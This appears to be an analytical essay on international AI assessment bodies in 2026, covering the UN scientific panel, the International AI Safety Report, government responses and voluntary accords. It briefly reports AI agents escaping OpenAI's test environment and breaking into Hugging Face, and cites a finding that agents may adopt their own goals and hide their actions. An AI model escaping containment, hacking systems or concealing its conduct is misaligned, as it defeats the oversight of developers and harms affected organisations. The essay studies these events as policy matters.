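An annual report gives authors time to compare evidence from many fields, and governments know when to expect it. But at the rates in the table above, the tasks AI can finish may become 3.3 to 8 times as long before the next edition.

To keep pace with the technology, the International AI Safety Report issued two short Key Updates between its first and second full editions. The October 2025 update covered new capabilities and their implications for risk, and the November update covered technical safeguards and risk management. Both subjects belonged to the main report, so the updates told readers which of its findings had changed, and the work could be reused in the next edition. This approach suits gradual change across a known subject better than an event that nobody expected.

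The United Nations calls its panel a body "designed to move with the technology". The panel publishes thematic briefs, which do not have to update anything in its annual report. The first two briefs covered subjects that were not on the list its members had proposed in July.

The first, published on 21 September 2026, assessed the summer's break-in at Hugging Face by AI agents, about two months after the incident became public. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026) summarises its conclusions. The most immediate lesson was that people had overlooked basic cybersecurity. The more serious concern was that current training methods can lead agents to adopt their own goals and hide what they do.

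The panel separated what the incident showed from what might happen later. It did not predict a severe loss of control, but it also did not take the uncertainty as a reason to expect AI to stay controllable. This is a sensible way to handle a risk when there is no good estimate of its probability.

The brief also shows that publishing in separate pieces can lead to inconsistent definitions. It defines loss of control as people being unable to reliably direct, constrain or stop an autonomous system. Bengio and colleagues reserve the term for cases in which regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible. An incident could therefore count as loss of control in one document and not in the other, even though the same person chairs one body and co-chairs the other. A minister comparing the two might mistake a change in definition for an increase in danger.

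The second brief, on national AI capacity, appeared in November. According to UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, the panel found that countries can benefit from AI without developing frontier models, and that test questions written with native speakers help countries see how well a system works in their languages. The panel also gave examples of national training programmes and shared computing. This advice will probably be just as useful in a year, so the panel had much less to gain from publishing it quickly.

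### How much review can a fast assessment skip?

The panel released its first brief as an "advance unedited version", in time for world leaders' annual meeting in New York. The UN uses this label for texts that its editors have not finished preparing. The label does not show whether outside specialists had reviewed the science.

The brief was more useful because it came out while governments were discussing the incident and could still decide how to respond. But early accounts of a security breach are often incomplete and may turn out to be wrong, and delegates who read the brief in September may never see a corrected version. The panel's July report contained small mistakes even though its members had about four months to prepare it, which is a reason for caution about a brief written in half that time.

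The amount of review should depend on the kind of statement. One specialist can check a new benchmark score in an afternoon, and a mistake is easy to correct later. A claim that current training methods give AI agents goals of their own could affect laws in many countries, and experts disagree about how to interpret the evidence. That claim should go to outside reviewers, including some who doubt it, even if this delays a brief by a week or two. The panel could recruit these reviewers before an incident, so that it doesn't have to find them while governments wait.

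## How governments have received and used the findings

On 12 February 2026 the UN General Assembly appointed the 40 members of the UN Scientific Panel by 117 votes to 2. The United States and Paraguay voted against, and Tunisia and Ukraine abstained. Most governments have since spoken well of the panel, but there is little evidence that its findings, or those of the International AI Safety Report, have changed what any government does.

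### The American objection and the replies

According to the United Nations record, the United States asked for the vote. Six months earlier, the Assembly had adopted, without a vote, the resolution that created the panel. The American delegate now called the panel and the Global Dialogue on AI Governance a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence". She wanted the UN to focus on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid.

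According to Newsday (2026), she also said the United States would not give up authority over AI to international bodies that authoritarian governments might influence, and would instead work with "like-minded nations."

The argument about the UN's mandate would be stronger against a regulator than against a panel that only reviews research. The worry about authoritarian influence deserves more attention, since China and Russia both voted for the panel. But only three of its members are Chinese or Russian, and its reports don't need any government's approval.

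The delegate warned the UN against trying to "regulate or stifle" technologies that would decide economic and strategic competition. A panel with no power of its own could still give other countries reasons to regulate American products, and she may have had this indirect effect in mind.

Spain's delegate, speaking also for Costa Rica, came closest to answering the argument about the mandate when he said that AI makes countries depend on one another in ways no state can govern alone. Secretary-General Guterres argued that the panel would let all countries discuss AI "on an equal footing", whatever their technical capacity. Mexico and the Group of 77, the bloc of developing countries, regretted that there had been a vote at all. The bloc was not unanimous, however, since its members include Paraguay and Tunisia.

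The panel's supporters want different things from it. The Group of 77 (2026) asked for advice that would help developing countries get fair access to AI, and for international cooperation on financing, technology transfer and access to data. It also wanted the panel's findings to inform the Dialogue. China asked the panel to treat capacity-building (helping countries develop their own skills and institutions) as a "core issue". The European Union stressed scientific excellence and independence, and the UK wanted the panel to publish its working methods.

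China and the developing countries were therefore mostly concerned with relevance, and the Europeans with credibility. So far the panel has done more about relevance. Its second thematic brief covered national AI capacity, a subject its members had not listed in July, while its rules of procedure are still unpublished. There is no evidence that governments pressed for the brief, but they can influence the panel as well as be influenced by it.

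The United States also declined to back the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, although the 2025 edition had named the US Department of Commerce among its supporters. Bengio confirmed that American officials commented on drafts of the new edition but would not sign the final version. Their refusal did not change the text. The department gave no reason, so it is unclear whether the officials disliked the content or the decision was part of a wider American retreat from international agreements.

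### Citations at the summits

Governments may cite an assessment in a speech or declaration. They may take up a subject, or define a problem differently, because of what the experts found. They may also pass a law, spend money or refuse a product when they otherwise would not have. Citations are easy to find but can be made only out of politeness. Effects on decisions matter most but are the hardest to prove, because nobody can observe what a government would have done without the assessment.

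The texts that governments have agreed rarely even cite the findings. The first full edition of the safety report came out in January 2025, just before a summit in Paris. The AI Action Summit's *Statement on Inclusive and Sustainable Artificial Intelligence for People and the Planet* (2025) praises the earlier summits at Bletchley Park and in Seoul but does not name the report. The signatories did reaffirm "their commitment to initiate" the UN panel, which did not exist yet, and the Dialogue. The United States did not sign the statement, and neither did the UK, which had commissioned the report.

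The second edition came out on 3 February 2026, about two weeks before a summit in New Delhi. In *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (PR Newswire, 2026), the report's organisers said its findings would "inform discussions" there. The findings may have done so, but the summit's declaration names neither the report nor the UN panel. Its passage on safety says only that "deepening our understanding of the potential security aspects remains important" and recognises the importance of "industry-led voluntary measures".

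Timing partly explains this. The Council of the European Union's *AI Impact Summit Declaration* (2026) includes a draft dated 10 February that already has the same passage on safety, so negotiators had only a week to use the report after it was published. But 29 countries had nominated advisers who saw the report in draft, and their governments could have asked for a mention earlier.

The declaration had much wider support than the Paris statement. Fortune (2026) reported that 88 countries and international organisations adopted it, including the United States and China, and India's Ministry of External Affairs (2026) now lists 92. Its vaguer text was presumably easier to sign, but the published draft does not show whether anyone asked for references to the two assessment bodies or objected to them.

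Guterres mentioned the UN panel in speeches. He told the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi that the General Assembly had just appointed the panel's members (*Secretary-General's remarks at the AI Impact Summit Opening Ceremony*). He made much more use of its work on 6 July, when he opened the first Global Dialogue in Geneva. According to the transcript in the United Nations' *Setting the Scene*, he told delegates that "the science carries three warnings", about the speed of AI, the concentration of power in a few companies and countries, and the difficulty of telling truth from falsehood.

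The panel's co-chairs also presented their report to the delegates. Delegations from 163 countries and more than 60 ministers attended, according to CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs’ Summary finally published* (2026). But Guterres speaks for the UN and not for its members, so his speech is better evidence that the panel's host valued the findings than that governments did.

### Did the findings shape the agenda?

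ITU, the UN telecommunications agency, which helped run the Dialogue, says that delegates addressed the panel's findings in discussions on four themes: AI's opportunities and implications, unequal access, safety, and human rights with human oversight. The panel is unlikely to have chosen these themes. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) describes six months of consultations before the meeting, and the panel published its report only five days before it.

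Guterres's plan for AI companies to disclose the carbon, water and land footprint of their systems was not a response to the panel's published report, although the report covers AI's environmental effects. He promoted the plan in Geneva but had launched it two weeks earlier, before the report was public. His proposed pledge on child safety could owe more to the panel, whose report has a section on children, but he said that it built on work by the UN, its members and others.

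The summary that the Dialogue's two co-chairs wrote afterwards matches the panel's findings most closely. In an extract in the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, the co-chairs say that AI's promise depends on building "capacity, not access alone". The panel had likewise concluded that countries fall behind because they lack both access to AI and the ability to influence its development. But developing countries had been asking for capacity-building since before the panel existed, and governments had ranked it first in the consultations, while most other groups had put safety first. The panel may therefore have given governments evidence for a priority they already held.

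Better evidence of influence comes from Tanner and colleagues' summary of a private discussion among policy specialists on 23 July. Participants thought that international meetings were converging on the same AI risks, partly because of the two assessments. They also thought the UN panel's report was taking the UN's discussion beyond capacity-building into safety and security. The participants were well informed, but they are anonymous, so readers cannot tell whether any of them had worked on either report.

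Incidents seem to have done more than assessments to put AI on governments' agenda. In September 2026, the leaders of 135 countries mentioned AI in their speeches to the General Assembly, up from close to 50 a year earlier and three in 2017. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN's technology envoy, gave these figures in an interview with the journalist Goldberg and linked the growing concern to cases in which AI models hacked into websites. The panel's brief on the Hugging Face break-in also came out in September, too late for most leaders to have planned their speeches around it.

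A brief can still affect how governments discuss an incident once it has their attention. On 23 November the UN and Barbados held a summit on AI safety in Bridgetown. Panel member Vukosi Marivate said there that models performed much worse in African languages and Caribbean creoles than in other languages, according to Berliner Zeitung's *Größter Machttransfer in der Geschichte der Menschheit*. The panel's second brief had just recommended tests in local languages, and WAM (2026) reports that Guterres asked for help so that countries could test AI in their own conditions.

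Gill helped organise the summit and also coordinates the panel's secretariat, so the apparent influence may instead reflect the same UN officials promoting the idea in both places.

### Effects on laws

The two cases where a scientific assessment most likely affected law both involve the International AI Safety Report. Tanner and colleagues write that the incident-reporting rules in SB 53, a California law on frontier AI, draw on that report and on a separate report for the state. They also write that participants believed Chinese AI law uses the safety reports' three categories of risk (misuse, malfunctions and systemic risks), and that this has affected how officials track those risks.

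Categories matter in a reporting law because a company may not have to report an incident that fits none of them. But borrowing a category is a smaller effect than persuading a legislature to act. California had its own expert report, and Tanner and colleagues do not identify the Chinese provisions. To show that the assessment changed either law, someone would need a draft of that law written before the assessment, or an official's account of what the assessment changed.

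No comparable evidence exists for the UN panel, which published its first report only five months ago. By contrast, when British ministers warned businesses about Anthropic's Mythos model, they cited AISI's judgement of it. A test of a named product is easier to act on than a general statement about frontier AI, and it makes it easier to show afterwards why the government acted.

### No duty to respond

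Governments can ignore either international report without breaking any rule, because no AI treaty obliges them to consider expert advice as the Montreal Protocol does. The UN panel presents its findings to the Dialogue, which cannot make binding decisions. Tanner and colleagues note that the Dialogue's current mandate covers only one more meeting, in May 2027, although the panel's members serve until February 2029. For the last 21 months of their term, the members could publish findings with no regular meeting of governments to discuss them.

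The American government has relied on voluntary measures. An executive order of June 2026 invites developers to give federal agencies up to 30 days of access to a model before its release, and explicitly rules out compulsory licensing.

On 29 September, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence ("Super Intelligence" is the name Trump now prefers for AI). Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* lists the accord's four layers of control. Each company should monitor its models' abilities and behaviour, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an independent outside auditor, and have an independent committee of its board oversee all of this.

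The accord has no penalties and does not specify who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply, according to NDTV Profit's *Robust Internal Control* (2026). Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards* (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026) quotes him as saying that the companies were "going to be policing each other". The accord's text allows that it may later make sense to turn the commitments into law.

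There is no sign that the accord was influenced by the UN panel's July call for independent testing or by its brief on the Hugging Face break-in, which was published eight days before the accord. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had all disclosed incidents in which models reached beyond their test environments, and these are enough to explain why the accord tells companies to stop their models from hacking other systems. Two weeks after the accord, the scientists' letter calling for an international body said voluntary commitments were not enough.

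### What Guterres proposed in November

Guterres made his most ambitious request at the opening of the Bridgetown summit, where he asked governments to develop a shared framework for managing AI risks "within the next year", with "independent and credible oversight" (The Times of Israel, *UN chief calls for AI risk management framework within a year*, 2026).

At the end of the day he issued a weaker call, asking governments only to "begin discussions" on such a framework, according to dpa-AFX. Berliner Zeitung described the hosts' closing declaration as a political appeal with no firm promises of money and found no evidence of commitments from Washington or Beijing. Guterres leaves office at the end of December, so his successor will have to decide whether to pursue the one-year deadline.

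Gill told Goldberg that under the framework countries would make their own choices but share some features, such as common terms, comparable evaluations, stronger national testing and the exchange of information about serious incidents and near misses. He told Goldberg it would not be "uniform global regulation", and HeadTopics' *UN Secretary-General to Host AI Safety Summit in Barbados* reports that he said it would not be a treaty either.

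It is hard to see how independent oversight would work on that basis. Guterres wants independent testing of advanced models, but an overseer without a treaty or national law behind it would have to ask developers for access, as most evaluators do now, and a company could refuse. The framework might still help governments share information about incidents, which they can do without a company's permission.

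Governments will have several chances to take up the idea in 2027. The Dialogue meets in New York in May, Switzerland hosts an AI summit in June, and G20 leaders meet in Manchester in December, shortly after Guterres's deadline.

### Should the panel be tied to such a framework?

With a formal link, some of the panel's readers would have to respond to its findings. If the framework set dates for reviewing safety measures, the panel could time its reports for those reviews. Governments could ask it specific questions, such as whether a type of evaluation was reliable enough to use in law. The panel could also get better evidence, because it would receive national incident reports in comparable form.

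The ozone panels show that experts can serve a binding agreement and still finalize their own reports, but governments have not agreed on a goal for AI as they had for ozone. If the AI panel's wording could trigger new duties for governments, they would have a reason to demand a say over it, as they do at the IPCC, and the panel could lose its current control over its text.

A panel that helped design a framework would also find it awkward to report later that the framework was failing. And because the United States rejects UN governance of AI, a closer link to the framework could increase American opposition to the panel and might discourage American scientists from serving on it.

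The panel is still not wholly separate from politics. In the United Nations' *Informal meeting of the plenary to hear a briefing* (2026), the panel's co-chair, Maria Ressa, told governments on 19 June that the window to act was open and added, "That is what we are asking you to do." She did not recommend a particular policy. She also described the report as "the floor of our concern, not the ceiling", because 40 scientists had to agree on it. A government that wanted to use the report to set legal limits would need to know how much more concerned some members were, but the report does not include that information.

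For now, the case for keeping the panel separate is stronger, mainly because it has no framework to join. Governments could still promise to respond publicly to the panel's main findings at each Dialogue, without any right to change them. That would show which findings they had considered or ignored.

### When the host of most leading developers rejects the panel

The United States has about 75% of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers, and China has 15%, according to estimates in UN News' *The science is here*. American opposition therefore matters more than opposition from almost any other country. Unlike the UN, the US government can require American developers to test their models or share information. It can also discourage them from cooperating with outsiders, as it did when it asked them to withhold new models from AISI.

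Some American involvement continues despite the opposition. Two Americans serve on the panel, as do researchers from American companies. The United States sent officials to the Geneva Dialogue, where a White House adviser spoke about AI adoption and economic growth, and it was due to send a senior diplomat to Bridgetown. American officials can also use the panel's reports without crediting the UN.

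China supports the panel but is also building its own organisation. Tanner and colleagues report that 29 countries signed an agreement in July to establish the World AI Cooperation Organization, which will probably have its headquarters in Shanghai. No Western country took part. The United States leads a separate group concerned with supply chains for AI and computer chips. If governments sort themselves into such groups, a report by scientists from both sides could become more useful as a common reference, but it would be harder to get both sides to act on it.

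The panel has most to offer countries that cannot test models themselves. Guterres said in Bridgetown that 111 of the countries at the Geneva Dialogue had never taken part in a debate on AI. Gill cited World Bank figures showing that high-income countries have 500 teams that respond to computer security incidents, while low-income countries have six. The government of a low-income country is unlikely to evaluate a frontier model soon, but it still has to decide whether to use one in its hospitals or tax office.

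Such governments have some power as customers. Mia Mottley, the prime minister of Barbados, said in Bridgetown that her government should buy AI systems only on the condition that it can switch them off. She also thought an AI company should pay if its agent hacked a Barbadian bank. French President Emmanuel Macron argued that companies should have to accept a set of security principles before selling in a market. An assessment could help a small country decide which conditions to demand, such as test results in its own language, and which of a seller's claims to doubt.

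Barbados has fewer than 300,000 people, so a large developer could easily refuse its terms. Those terms would be harder to refuse if many countries made the same demands, and a shared assessment could help them agree on what to ask for. There is no public evidence yet that any government has used the panel's report this way.

Conditions of purchase also don't reduce the risk from models that nobody has bought. The agents that broke into Hugging Face escaped during OpenAI's internal training and testing, before any customer could have set terms. Barbados can learn of this danger from the panel, but reducing it depends mainly on the companies and the American government.
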